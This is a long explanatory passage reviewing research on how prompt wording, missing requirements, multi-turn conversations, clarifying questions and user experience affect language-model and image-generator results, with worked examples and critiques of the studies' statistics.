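A ceiling on the scores could produce much of this pattern. If all eleven answers score 92, the standard deviation is zero. If one of them scores 30 instead, the mean drops to 86.4 and the standard deviation rises to 17.8. Good answers have little room to score higher, so most of the spread will come from low scores. The scale also limits the spread. The standard deviation cannot exceed about 14 when the mean is 98, but it can reach about 40 when the mean is 80. The fitted line reaches zero spread at a mean of 93.6, close to the top of the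 scale, as one would expect if most answers score near there and some score much lower.

Each point also represents a group of wordings. An easy task tends to get good answers however someone words it, and a harder one gets a mixture, so the line may reflect the difficulty of tasks more than the quality of prompts. The scoring also adds some spread, because the judge saw all eleven answers together and had instructions to use the full range and to give different scores even for subtle differences.

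Xie and colleagues then compared the most stable, high-scoring instructions with the rest. Specialist terms and explicit directions such as "compare and contrast" were more common in the stable, high-scoring group, so they built a program that adds such features to a prompt. For coding, the mean score rose from 77.2 to 83.2 and the standard deviation fell from 13.0 to 7.7. For creative writing, the standard deviation also fell, from 9.1 to 4.3, but so did the mean, from 78.9 to 72.6. Health questions followed the same pattern less sharply, so greater stability doesn't always come with better answers. The program also changes what the user asks for, in one example turning a request to sort a list into one for a particular sorting algorithm, so part of the gain may come from filling in missing requirements.

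### The interaction of wording and question

If some wordings were simply better than others, a user could find the best one and keep it. Sadrieh measured how far this is from the truth by comparing two gaps. The first is the gap between the best and worst wording on a single question, averaged over all questions. The second is the gap between the best and worst wording's average scores. The share of the first gap that a fixed ranking of wordings cannot explain is

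interaction share = 1 − (gap between average scores) / (average gap on single questions)

Wordings A and B from the earlier example both scored 80 out of 100 but disagreed on 20 questions. The average gap on single questions is 0.20 and the gap between average scores is 0, so the interaction share is 100%. If A instead got 20 questions right that B missed, and B got none right that A missed, both gaps would be 0.20 and the share would be zero.

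Sadrieh trained four open models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on eleven sets of questions that the models had not trained on. The interaction share averaged 54%, so comparing only average scores hides over half of the gap on a typical question. The share exceeded 70% on four of the sets, three about whether a text supports a claim and one about whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. It was only 15% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, because a few wordings did badly on nearly every question.

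These are shares of best-to-worst gaps, although the thesis sometimes calls them shares of statistical variance. Any share above zero means that no wording is best on every question while another is worst on every question. Random flips in the answers would also produce a high share, so the result does not show that particular wordings suit particular kinds of question. The share was lower in the larger models, falling from 66% to 41% in the Qwen family but only from 57% to 53% in the Llama family.

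### Conflicting updates in training

Developers often train models on several paraphrases of each request so that the models learn to treat them alike. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* suggests this may work less well than expected because paraphrases can call for opposite changes to a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. Training normally averages the changes over a batch of examples, so opposite changes partly cancel. For 57% of the parameters in Llama3.2-1B, at least two wordings of the same material called for opposite changes, and averaging shrank the update by about a fifth. In Llama3.1-8B, 63% of the trainable parameters had such a conflict.

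If the direction of every change were random, 94% of parameters would have a conflict among the five wordings, compared with the 57% observed. Overall, the updates pointed in broadly similar directions. Conflicts were most common in the early layers, perhaps because these layers depend more on the surface form of the text.

Sadrieh adapted two methods for combining separately trained models to resolve the conflicts. The one called PROMPT-TIES works as follows:

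1. For each wording, set the smallest 20% of the changes to zero.
2. For each parameter, add up the increases and decreases and choose the direction with the larger total.
3. Average only the changes in that direction.

Suppose five wordings produce changes of +0.6, +0.5, +0.4, −0.3 and −0.2 to one parameter, all large enough to be kept in the first step. The ordinary average is +0.2. PROMPT-TIES discards the two decreases and applies the average of the remaining changes, +0.5. The other method, PROMPT-DARE, drops a random 20% of the changes in the first step and scales up the rest. It gave similar results.

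The table compares PROMPT-TIES with ordinary averaging on the same batches. It shows the variance in score across wordings of a question, averaged over the questions that a model could answer under at least one wording. In the first pair of columns, the score is how much the model's written answer overlaps with the right one, and in the second pair it is whether the model gave the right option the highest probability.

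| Model | Written answer, ordinary | Written answer, PROMPT-TIES | Option ranking, ordinary | Option ranking, PROMPT-TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-1B | 0.119 | 0.067 | 0.170 | 0.151 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.111 | 0.056 | 0.064 | 0.063 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.034 | 0.026 | 0.144 | 0.149 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.034 | 0.034 | 0.058 | 0.058 |

PROMPT-TIES nearly halved the variance of written answers in the two small models, where training changed all the parameters. It helped much less in Llama3.1-8B and not at all in Qwen3-8B. Sadrieh trained these larger models with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. He suggests that LoRA updates lack a common coordinate system, so merging them parameter by parameter does not work. But the LoRA models were also the larger ones, so the weaker results could also be due to their size.

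The gain almost vanishes when the score depends on the ranking of options. Sadrieh argues that capable models already score near the top on this measure, leaving little to improve. That cannot explain the result for Llama3.2-1B, which ranked the right option first only about half the time. Merging may mainly have made the model express its answers more consistently, though when Sadrieh inspected six of the most variable questions by hand, the choices themselves were also more consistent. The merged model gave the same answer under every wording on four of the six, including one that it always got wrong. Merging also did little to narrow the gap between the average scores of the best and worst wordings.

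### Search, voting and training as remedies

Searching for a better prompt leaves the model unchanged. Some programs replace words one at a time and keep the changes that raise the score on a set of trial questions, while others ask a model to revise the prompt. The user needs trial questions with known answers, must pay for many runs, and has to repeat the search when the task changes. A prompt that works well on one model may not work well on another. When Sadrieh picked the best single training template for each dataset, the same template was best for both of his small models on only about 30% of the datasets. Search can eliminate a wording that does badly everywhere, but the effect of the remaining wordings will still depend on the question.

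Asking several ways and combining the answers can help where the best wording depends on the question, because a wording that fails on one question may be outvoted. Three wordings cost three times as much as one, and a vote only works when the answers are easy to compare, such as labels or numbers. It also depends on where the errors fall. Suppose that three wordings each answer 80 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly, and the majority decides:

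| How the errors overlap | Correct by majority vote |
|---|---|
| No two wordings miss the same question | 100 |
| Errors are independent | about 90 |
| All three miss the same 20 questions | 80 |
| Every missed question is missed by exactly two wordings | 70 |

If errors are independent, the chance that at least two wordings give the right answer is 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 0.896. If the wordings all miss the same 20 questions, the user runs three times as many queries and still gets 80% right. In the last row, the vote does worse than any of the wordings alone, because two wrong answers outvote a right one on 30 questions. Errors that don't come from the wording are likely to overlap. If a model has wrongly learned that two drugs are safe together, it may give that answer under all three wordings, and the unanimous vote will look like confirmation.

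Training for consistency adds no computation to each later question, but it requires access to the model's parameters. Each of Sadrieh's training runs took six to ten hours, using one high-end processor for a small model and four for a large one. Mixing paraphrases into the training data gave the best average score in three of his four models but did not reliably reduce the variance on single questions. PPCL, which penalises a model for giving different probabilities under different wordings, gave the lowest variance of any method in Llama3.1-8B. In both Qwen models, it did worse on every measure than training on the first template alone. In the Llama models, it made the probabilities more consistent on the kinds of task and wording used in training, but not on new ones. Training also shares a weakness with voting, because a model that gives the same wrong answer every time still counts as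 consistent.

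## What happens when the prompt leaves requirements out

Voting over several wordings can make a model's answers more consistent, but it cannot supply information that every wording lacks. Suppose a customer types "Plan a 7-day trip to China for me in July" into a company's travel assistant, which runs on a language model. The assistant might give only an itinerary through Beijing, Xi'an and Shanghai. It might add that the customer may need a visa, or add both the visa note and a warning about the summer weather. All three answers do what the customer asked, but if she gets the first, she could arrive at the airport without a visa she needs.

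The example is adapted from *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), which defines underspecification as leaving essential requirements out of a prompt, so that several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible. Prompt sensitivity is a different problem, in which two wordings of the same request get different answers and one of the answers is wrong. The three travel plans are all legitimate readings of the request, and rewording it will not settle which one the customer needs.

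The request leaves out a requirement (that the plan should cover visa rules) and a fact (which passport the customer holds). A model can meet the requirement without being told to, by including a general reminder about visas, but it can't work out from the request which passport the customer holds.

### How often models meet unstated requirements

Underspecification is a bigger problem for developers than for people making a single request. A customer who notices that her travel plan leaves out visas can ask about them, but the developer's instructions to the assistant have to work for every customer. Yang and colleagues therefore studied prompts that a developer writes once and uses many times.

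The study used 60 plausible requirements, 20 each for giving travel advice, explaining code and writing product descriptions. GPT-4o extracted some from published prompts, brainstormed others, and proposed the rest after examining sample outputs for errors. Three people then reviewed the requirements, and any that at least one of them found important were kept. For each requirement, either a short program or an LLM judge checked whether an output met it. The LLM judges agreed with human markers 95.6% of the time.

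Each prompt stated 10 of a task's 20 requirements, rotated so that each appeared equally often. The researchers could then compare how often outputs met a requirement when the prompt stated it and when it did not. They used GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama-3.3-70B, which newer models have since replaced.

Leaving a requirement out lowered the rate at which outputs met it by 22.6 points on average, and by 93.1 points in the largest case. In 41.1% of cases, the model still met the unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. This figure rose to 70.7% for format requirements, such as opening with a summary, which developers probably build into models during training because they suit most tasks. It was only 22.9% for conditional requirements, which apply only in some situations, such as weather warnings or visa reminders for trips that cross a border. Readers are also less likely to notice these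 omissions, because a customer can see that her plan has no headings but can't tell from reading it that a visa reminder is missing.

Models also met unstated requirements less consistently than stated ones. The rate at which a model met an unstated requirement varied across prompts with a standard deviation of 8.9 points, more than twice the figure for stated requirements. When Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3, this rate fell by more than 20 points for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost double the share for stated ones. A developer could therefore lose a behaviour when the model was updated, even if the prompt stayed the same. For example, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce text that was easy to skim, unless the prompt asked for it.

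The 41.1% figure depends on which requirements were on the list, and a different list could give a very different number. The comparison between stated and unstated requirements is more reliable because it uses the same list for both.

### The limits of a longer prompt

Writing down every requirement may not be enough, because models can follow each one less reliably when a prompt contains many. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B prompts that stated between one and 19 requirements. The models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 requirements, the rate fell to 79.7% for Llama and 85.0% for GPT-4o, which means that GPT-4o's average answer missed almost three of them.

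Some of the instructions conflicted. For example, making a product description easy to skim may require breaking another formatting rule. But compliance also fell for instructions with no obvious conflict. Llama's rate of mentioning transport options fell by 63.9 percentage points, and GPT-4o's rate of using analogies and examples fell by 81.3. Newer models may handle 19 instructions at once better, so the size of these drops is a poor guide to current systems.

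Many instructions in a long prompt also make no difference. Of the requirements taken from developers' existing prompts, 65.2% were ones that models almost always met even when the researchers left them out. The travel company has to think of visas before it can add a line about them. Adding the line will probably produce more visa reminders, but it may also make the model fail more often on another instruction.

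Yang and colleagues tried to avoid the crowding by searching automatically for a better prompt. They started from the prompts with 19 requirements and used Llama-3.3-70B. One of their two methods treats each requirement as a switch that is on (stated) or off (left out). Twenty switches allow more than a million combinations, so the program tests only nine prompts, using the results to choose which combination to try next. The other method has a model repeatedly rewrite the whole prompt, guided by the validators' scores. Both methods score a prompt on all the requirements, stated or not, so the score includes any that the model meets by default.

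The switching method raised average accuracy by 3.8 points and the rewriting method by 5.8. The average of these gains is the 4.8% improvement reported in the paper's abstract. The switching method turned off about half of the requirements and shortened the prompts by more than 40%. Most of its gain came from product descriptions, where accuracy rose from 83.5% to 92.2%. On travel advice, neither method gained a full point. OpenAI's own prompt optimiser, which had no access to the validators, made the travel prompts about four times as long and barely changed their accuracy.

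These methods need a validator for every requirement, so they do not find requirements that nobody has thought of. They can only help a developer decide which known requirements, such as a line about visas, are worth including in the prompt.

### Requirements that arrive over several messages

In a conversation, users can start with a rough request and add details as they go. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works by splitting 600 complete instructions into pieces. The instructions covered six tasks, including writing code, solving maths problems and summarising documents. One maths problem, for example, began with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" Separate later messages gave the number of snowballs he needed, how fast he made them and how fast they melted.

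GPT-4o mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. The conversation ended when the tested model gave a correct answer or the user had no more pieces to reveal, so the tested model could make several attempts. As a control, the researchers put all the pieces into one message as a list.

The 15 models scored 39% lower on average when the instructions arrived in pieces over several turns than when they had the original instructions from the start. When they received the same pieces together in one list, they kept 95.1% of their original performance, so almost all of the loss must come from spreading the information over several turns. In a smaller test, two turns were enough to cause the loss.

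To see what kind of loss this was, Laban and colleagues ran every instruction ten times and computed two measures from the scores:

aptitude = 90th percentile

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude is a model's near-best result on a task, and unreliability is the gap between its good and bad runs. Splitting the instructions reduced aptitude by 16% and raised unreliability by 112%, so the models could often still do the task, but far less consistently.

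The measures exaggerate this contrast. Four of the six tasks were scored as 100 for a pass or 0 for a fail. If a model passes all ten runs with the complete instruction but only three with the split one, its 90th-percentile score is 100 in both cases, so its measured aptitude is unchanged and the whole loss counts as unreliability.

Repeating the information helped only partly. The table shows average scores on the four pass-or-fail tasks:

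| How the user gave the information | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction in one message | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| All pieces listed in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One piece per turn | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One piece per turn, with earlier pieces repeated each time | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| One piece per turn, then all pieces restated at the end | 76.6 | 66.5 |

In the last row, as in the second, the model gets every piece in a single message, but the earlier conversation is still in its context, and GPT-4o scores 14 points lower. Laban and colleagues found that models tended to attempt a full answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then keep relying on that answer after new information had contradicted it. In the travel example, a model might build a route around a July festival before the customer mentions that she can't stand crowds, and then patch the route when it should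 start again.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested whether a model's own earlier replies contribute to the drop in scores when instructions are split across messages. They replayed finished conversations with the user's messages unchanged, replaced every earlier reply from the model with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577, on a scale from 0 to 1. That gain is only about a seventh of the average loss from splitting the instructions in the same study. On the pass-or-fail tasks, the change turned 51% of the failures into passes but 15% of the passes into failures. Erasing the replies helped most when the model had to call software functions, and it hurt when the model had to write code, perhaps because it also removed useful work. Earlier replies are therefore part of the cause,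 but deleting them all is an unreliable fix.

Training may be a better remedy. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a method for training a model to hold back its answer in the early turns, then answer as it would have if given the complete instruction. It raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on split instructions from 44.7% to 71.7%. So, at least in a small model, much of the loss comes from behavior that developers can change.

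Until they do, Laban and colleagues advise users to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, then paste the result into a new conversation. The travel customer would get a better plan by starting again with her dates, budget and dislikes in one message. The advice applies mainly to tasks where a new detail can change the whole answer. Two models translated a document just as well when they received it a few sentences at a time, because each part was nearly a separate task.

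### Clarifying questions

A model that asks for missing details before it starts could avoid both overloaded prompts and premature answers. Most of the evidence on this comes from coding agents, models that can edit files and run programs, because tests can show whether the finished software works.

Agents have tended not to ask about missing details unless told to. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o shorten 500 real bug reports to remove important details, and also play a user who knew the full report. Without an explicit instruction to interact, the agents worked from the shortened report without asking the user for the missing details. Only Claude Sonnet 4 (89% accuracy) and Claude Sonnet 3.5 (84%) did notably well at distinguishing complete reports from incomplete ones.

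Asking helped a great deal when it happened, raising success by up to 74% compared with working from the shortened report alone. Two studies from 2026 measured how much of the loss it makes good. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, had GPT-5 write the questions for another model that did the repairs. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, used 100 tasks based on real jobs from the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000, with a model playing the client. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed:

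| Model that wrote the code | No questions | With questions | Complete requirements | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed OSS 36B, with GPT-5 asking | 22.4 | 35.6 | 41.6 | 69% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6.0 | 49.0 | 75.0 | 62% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5.0 | 39.0 | 71.0 | 52% |

The scores of 5% and 6% may make asking look more valuable than it is. The tests in *SWE-Clar* can run a program only if it has the expected commands and input format. An agent that can't ask about these may fail even when its program does roughly what the client wanted. A real client could open the program and ask for a change.

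The last column falls short of 100% partly because agents stopped asking too soon. The nine models in *SWE-Clar* could ask unlimited questions, but on average they had fully uncovered only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements when they ended the conversation. Even when given every requirement, GPT-5.6 Luna met 93% of them, and only 75% of its programs met all of theirs. Each task had about five requirements, and meeting them all at once was still difficult for this 2026 model.

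The timing of the questions also mattered. Li and colleagues let the same two models continue asking questions while they wrote the code, instead of settling everything in advance. Luna's success rate fell from 49% to 26% and GLM-5.3 Flash's from 39% to 13%. The researchers tentatively suggest that the agents mixed up old assumptions with new answers, much as models do when a user reveals an instruction piece by piece.

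Questions also take up the user's time. In *Asking What Matters*, GPT-5 asked about five questions per task, and only 37% were about missing information that the full report contained. The rest were about details that the report already gave or that its writer probably didn't know. Users can usually say which version of a program they have, but not which version would be best. Success levelled off as the number of questions grew, while the proportion that users could answer fell. Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained a small model to prefer answerable questions about the details that mattered most. It asked only three questions per task and had a success rate of 36.8%, about the same as GPT-5's.

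Scale AI's *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) combines both sides of this trade-off in one score:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the agent's questions that address a real gap, recall is the share of the gaps that it asks about, and the score is the harmonic mean of the two. If the travel request has two important gaps, the customer's passport and her budget, an assistant that asks 20 questions and covers both has a precision of 0.1 and a recall of 1, for a score of 0.18. An assistant that asks only about the passport scores 0.67. Scale AI reports that leading coding agents "collapse" on incomplete specifications, but that training a 32-billion-parameter model on this score improved both its questions and its results.

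*CONTRA* (2026) describes a way to filter questions by whether the answer would change the program's behaviour. The same test works for planning a trip. The customer's passport affects what she must do before she leaves, so it is worth asking about, but her reason for choosing July may not change the plan.

All these coding studies used simulated users who had the complete requirements and answered patiently. In *SWE-Clar*, a second model also checked the client's replies for mistakes. Real people may not know what they want until someone asks. In *Follow-Up Questions Improve Generative AI Output and User Experience*, Tix (2024) ran two experiments in which people requested a one-page document of their own choosing and answered the model's follow-up questions. They then compared a document based on their answers with one based on the request alone, and tended to prefer the first. They valued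 thought-provoking questions more than those that only gathered information. Preferences are weaker evidence than passed tests, but these suggest that a good question can help users discover a requirement as well as state it.

### Whether stronger models can infer the rest

Much of this evidence comes from older models, and some results suggest that stronger models are better at working out what the user meant. In Yang and colleagues' tests, o3-mini almost always met an unstated requirement in 44.7% of cases, compared with about 37% for Llama-3.3-70B. In *Ambig-SWE*, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its full-report success rate by asking questions, while Claude Sonnet 3.5 reached about 80%. However, Sonnet 4 could take up to 100 steps per task and Sonnet 3.5 only 30, so the comparison doesn't measure ability alone.

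Missing requirements are also often harder to infer than they are in software repair. Sonnet 4 compensated for missing details by searching the existing code and trying several solutions, but a travel assistant has no comparable record of its customer to search. Qwen 3 Coder, another strong model, filled gaps from its own knowledge, but it may have seen some of the reports in training because they came from a public benchmark.

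A model's score on complete instructions was a poor guide to how much it lost when the instructions were split. In Laban and colleagues' experiment, the best models of early 2025, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, lost about as much as the small ones. All 15 of those models have since been superseded, but the 2026 study that erased models' earlier replies gave largely the same instructions to some newer ones. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points and Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, which is less than GPT-4o's 19.3 but still a good deal. Grok 4.5 scored highest on complete instructions, but Luna lost less when they were split.

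GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model with results on incomplete requests, came first in *SWE-Clar* but still failed 33 of the 100 tasks after asking all the questions it chose to ask. Li and colleagues did not test it with complete requirements or without letting it ask questions, so their results can't show how many of those failures came from missing information or how much Astra could have inferred by itself.

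Better inference can help only where the prompt, the available files or common practice gives some clue to what the user wants. A stronger model may well learn to mention visas whenever a trip crosses a border. But if a client orders booking software and doesn't say which cancellations qualify for a refund, several rules are equally sensible and only the client knows the right one. The model has to ask, or choose a rule and point out the choice so the client can correct it.

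## How much a user's prompting adds to the result

What the client writes about refunds clearly matters, but it is harder to say how much prompts contribute in general. People tend to write different prompts when they have a better model, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of the model. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* by running people's prompts on a model those people had not used.

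### Copying a picture

The experiment ran online in December 2023, with a final sample of 1,893 participants. Each participant saw one of 15 target images and tried to get an image generator to reproduce it as closely as possible. They had 25 minutes to submit at least ten prompts, and earned $4, plus $8 if their best image scored in the top fifth. The generator did not retain earlier attempts, so every prompt had to be self-contained.

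The researchers randomly assigned each person to DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 rewriting the prompts, without telling them which. They scored the images with CLIP, a neural network that turns a picture into a list of numbers, by measuring how closely each image's numbers matched the target's. Because the same prompt can give different images, they generated ten for each prompt and averaged the scores.

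People with DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher than people with DALL-E 2, a modest gain of about 0.19 standard deviations. They also wrote prompts that were 24% longer. To find out how much the different prompts contributed, Jahani and colleagues ran each group's prompts on both models. The table shows the scores relative to DALL-E 2 users on their own model:

| Who wrote the prompts | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
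|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 users | 0 | +0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 users | +0.0020 | +0.0164 |

Switching from DALL-E 2 to DALL-E 3 raised the score of the old prompts by 0.0084, which is 51% of the total gain. The other 49% came from the prompts people wrote while using DALL-E 3. Those prompts made no clear difference on DALL-E 2, so their extra description seems to have helped only when the model could use it.

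"About half" is a rough estimate. The p-value for the prompting effect, 0.024, implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.001 to 0.015. If the model's own contribution was 0.0084, the share due to prompting could be anywhere from a tenth to nearly two thirds. Two other ways of scoring the images give shares of 45% and 56%.

No participant switched models during the experiment. Random assignment makes it likely that the model caused the difference in prompts, but people who had used DALL-E 2 for a year might have taken longer to adjust to a new model. The generators are also old, and the experiment measured success by similarity to a target image. Most people who ask for a picture, a letter or a plan don't already have a perfect copy of it, so the 49% can't be applied to those tasks.

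The participants also improved with practice. In a straight-line fit over the ten attempts, the average score rose by about 0.0011 per attempt with DALL-E 2 and 0.0021 with DALL-E 3. For DALL-E 3 users, the total gain from the first attempt to the tenth was about 0.019, slightly more than the average gap between the two models. But they saw the target beside every attempt and could tell what was wrong. Someone who asks about a drug interaction has no correct answer to compare with the reply, so she may learn much less from repeated attempts.

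### Designing a logo

The peer-reviewed version of *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* adds an experiment from the summer of 2025, in which 1,857 people used the same generators to design a logo. Each worked from a short brief, such as one for a family brewery in Vermont that wanted a pine tree, hops and barley. GPT-4.1 nano, a small language model, judged which of two logos better met the brief, and the researchers turned millions of these comparisons into quality scores.

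DALL-E 3 users again wrote prompts about a quarter longer than DALL-E 2 users, but this time the model accounted for about 93% of the gain and the prompts for only 7%, too little to distinguish from zero. The judging may have hidden a small benefit from the prompts. People asked to compare logos disagreed so often that the researchers decided not to rely on their ratings, and an LLM judge's preferences do not establish which logo is better.

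The researchers attribute the contrast to the type of task, since copying a picture has a fixed goal and designing a logo is open-ended. The amount of information that only the user has may matter more. The participant's description was the generator's only source of information about the target image, so each accurate detail brought the copy closer. A logo brief is a few lines long, and a participant could pass it on as written. Anything she added was mostly a matter of taste, which there was no reason to expect the judge to share.

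### Automatic rewriting

Some services rewrite users' requests before the model receives them. DALL-E 3, for example, normally had GPT-4 add detail to each request or rephrase it before it reached the image model. In each experiment, one group used DALL-E 3 this way without knowing that their requests were being rewritten.

In the copying task, rewriting reduced DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2 by 58%, with a confidence interval of 40% to 76%. The true reduction may be larger, because the researchers could limit rewriting in the comparison group but not stop it. In the logo task, the advantage was 3% larger with rewriting, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

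Jahani and colleagues found that GPT-4 often added irrelevant details to a prompt or slightly changed its meaning. It had the participant's words but not the target image, so any detail it added was a guess. If someone described a red chair beside a window and GPT-4 added a vase and evening light, the picture might be more attractive, but it would be a worse copy. Because the rewriting was hidden, the participant would not know where the vase came from and might waste several attempts trying to remove it.

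Rewriting can also help, as Xie and colleagues' program did with coding but not with creative writing. The benefit probably depends less on how open-ended the task is than on whether the program can work out the missing detail.

### When a better model calls for less effort

Jahani and colleagues also propose a formula for how the user's work and the model's ability combine:

Q = 1 − exp(−θsx)

Q is the quality of the result, from 0 to 1, θ is the model's capacity, s is the user's skill, and x is the effort she puts into the prompt. Each extra unit of effort removes the same proportion of the remaining shortfall in quality, so early effort improves the result more than later effort.

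Effort also costs the user time and attention, at a rate of k per unit. She chooses the amount of effort that makes Q − kx as large as possible, which means stopping when another unit would cost as much as it adds. As long as θs is greater than k, the best effort and the resulting quality are

x* = ln(θs/k) / (θs)

Q* = 1 − k/(θs)

Take a user with a skill of 0.5 and an effort cost of 0.1. The table shows what happens when she moves from a weak model to a moderate one, and from a fairly good model to the best possible:

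| | θ rises from 0.3 to 0.5 | θ rises from 0.6 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best effort | 2.70 to 3.67 | 3.66 to 3.22 |
| Quality | 0.33 to 0.60 | 0.67 to 0.80 |
| Change due to the model, at the old effort | +0.16 | +0.17 |
| Change due to the new effort | +0.11 | −0.04 |

In the first upgrade, the better model makes extra work on the prompt more worthwhile, and that work accounts for about two fifths of the gain. In the second, the user could have reached a quality of 0.84 by working as hard as before, but she works less and accepts 0.80 because the effort she saves is worth about 0.044 to her and the quality she gives up is worth only 0.040.

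The 2025 preprint states that the best effort rises with the model's capacity, but the formula does not support this in general. The rate of change is

dx*/dθ = (1 − ln(θs/k)) / (θ²s)

This is positive only when ln(θs/k) is less than 1, so θs must be less than e × k, where e is about 2.718. With k at 0.1, effort peaks when θs is about 0.27. The first upgrade raises θs from 0.15 to 0.25, which is entirely below the peak, while the second raises it from 0.30 to 0.50, which is entirely above it.

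In this formula, effort peaks when quality is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, whatever the skill and cost. A better model therefore leads users to put in more effort while their results are below that level, and less once they are above it. The preprint also assumes that the cost of effort is low, which makes k small and puts most users above the peak. Under that assumption, its claim that skilled users gain more from adjusting their prompts means only that they lose less quality when they reduce their effort. The peer-reviewed version says more cautiously that the best amount of effort "may change" as models improve.

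The formula is a simplification, and it doesn't fit the copying experiment especially well. In the first upgrade above, the extra effort would have raised quality by 0.09 on the old model too, nearly as much as on the new one. In the experiment, the prompts written for DALL-E 3 added 0.0079 on DALL-E 3 and only 0.0020 on DALL-E 2, although the DALL-E 2 estimate is too imprecise to rule out a benefit similar to the one on DALL-E 3.

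A more capable model may need more guidance from its users, or less. DALL-E 3 users wrote longer prompts and, when copying a picture, got better results by doing so. But InstructGPT followed plain requests better than GPT-3 did when given worked examples, so its users could leave the examples out.

### Prompts and experience in everyday use

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026), from the company that makes the Claude models, looked for signs of prompting skill in a million ordinary conversations from one week in November 2025. Claude estimated how many years of schooling a reader would need to understand each user's prompts, and how many to understand the replies.

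The two averages were strongly correlated, at 0.925 across 117 countries and 0.928 across Washington DC and 49 US states (all but Wyoming). Appel and colleagues take this to suggest that "how humans prompt the AI determines how effective it can be".

That claim is much stronger than the correlation supports. Understanding a question about enzyme kinetics takes an educated reader, and so does understanding a good answer to it, whereas a request for a pancake recipe and its answer are easy to follow. If one country sends more technical questions, its averages for both questions and answers will be higher even if nobody there is better at prompting. The same model also rated both the questions and the answers, so if it rates technical vocabulary too highly, it would raise both scores.

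The figures are also averages for whole countries and states, which can correlate closely even when individual conversations do not. Anthropic partly addresses this objection in a later edition of the index, which reports a correlation of 0.87 across conversations, with replies usually needing about one more year of schooling than the prompts. But the subject still makes a large difference. Prompts that led to academic papers needed more than 16 years of schooling on average, while those that led to recipes needed fewer than ten.

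Replies that take more schooling to read aren't necessarily better. In the November data, Claude judged 70% of conversations successful on tasks whose prompts needed less than a high-school education, but 66% on college-level tasks. Success was also lower, on average, in countries where prompts needed more schooling. Appel and colleagues suggest that educated users may attempt harder tasks. This is plausible, and if so, a prompt's reading level is a poor measure of how well someone prompts.

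In the same report, Claude judged 67% of conversations on its website successful, compared with 49% of single requests from other companies' software. Users on the website can correct a misunderstanding and try again over several messages. Success also fell much more slowly in these conversations as tasks got longer. In a straight-line projection, their success rate falls to 50% at tasks that would take a person about 19 hours, compared with 3.5 hours for the single requests.

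Laban and colleagues found that spreading a request over several turns lowered scores, but their simulated user only revealed instructions that could have been given at the start. A real user can react to mistakes in the model's draft. The comparison between the website and the business software doesn't show how much the extra messages helped, though, because the two handle different tasks and people choose which tasks to bring to a model.

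The most direct evidence on experience comes from the *Learning curves* edition of the index (Anthropic, 2026), which compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users in a sample of conversations from February 2026. The introduction gives the experienced group a 10% higher success rate, and the detailed analysis puts the difference at about 5 percentage points. The gap shrank to about 3 points when Anthropic compared users only within the same narrow type of task. It was about 4 points when Anthropic also adjusted for the model, the country and whether the use was for work, study or personal purposes.

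These adjustments make it unlikely that experienced users did better only because they chose easier types of task, but they don't rule out differences between the users. Early users may be more technical or know more about their subjects. A financial analyst, for example, can ask for a valuation more precisely than a student can, even if neither has learned anything about prompting. Anthropic raises this possibility, and also suggests that people for whom Claude worked badly may have stopped using it.

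The average success rate could also rise because less successful users leave. Suppose 100 people sign up, and conversations succeed 75% of the time for half of them and 55% for the other half, for an average of 65%. If half of the less successful group leave within six months and nobody learns anything, the average among those who remain is about 68%. That rise of about 3 points is roughly the gap that Anthropic found within the same type of task.

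Claude also judged which conversations had succeeded, without checking what happened to the work afterwards. Experienced users tended to go back and forth with the model more, which might have improved the result or just made the conversation look more successful. A study would have to follow the same users over time to show that people learn to prompt. It could test whether the prompts themselves cause the improvement by giving experienced and new users the same task, running their prompts on the same model and having someone else mark the answers.

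### Politeness, threats, personas and working step by step

Much popular advice on prompting is easier to test because it consists of phrases that anyone can add to a question. *Research and Insights*, from Wharton Generative AI Labs at the University of Pennsylvania's business school, summarizes a series of such experiments called Prompting Science. The researchers mostly used difficult exam questions and asked each one many times, which helps to separate the effect of a phrase from chance.

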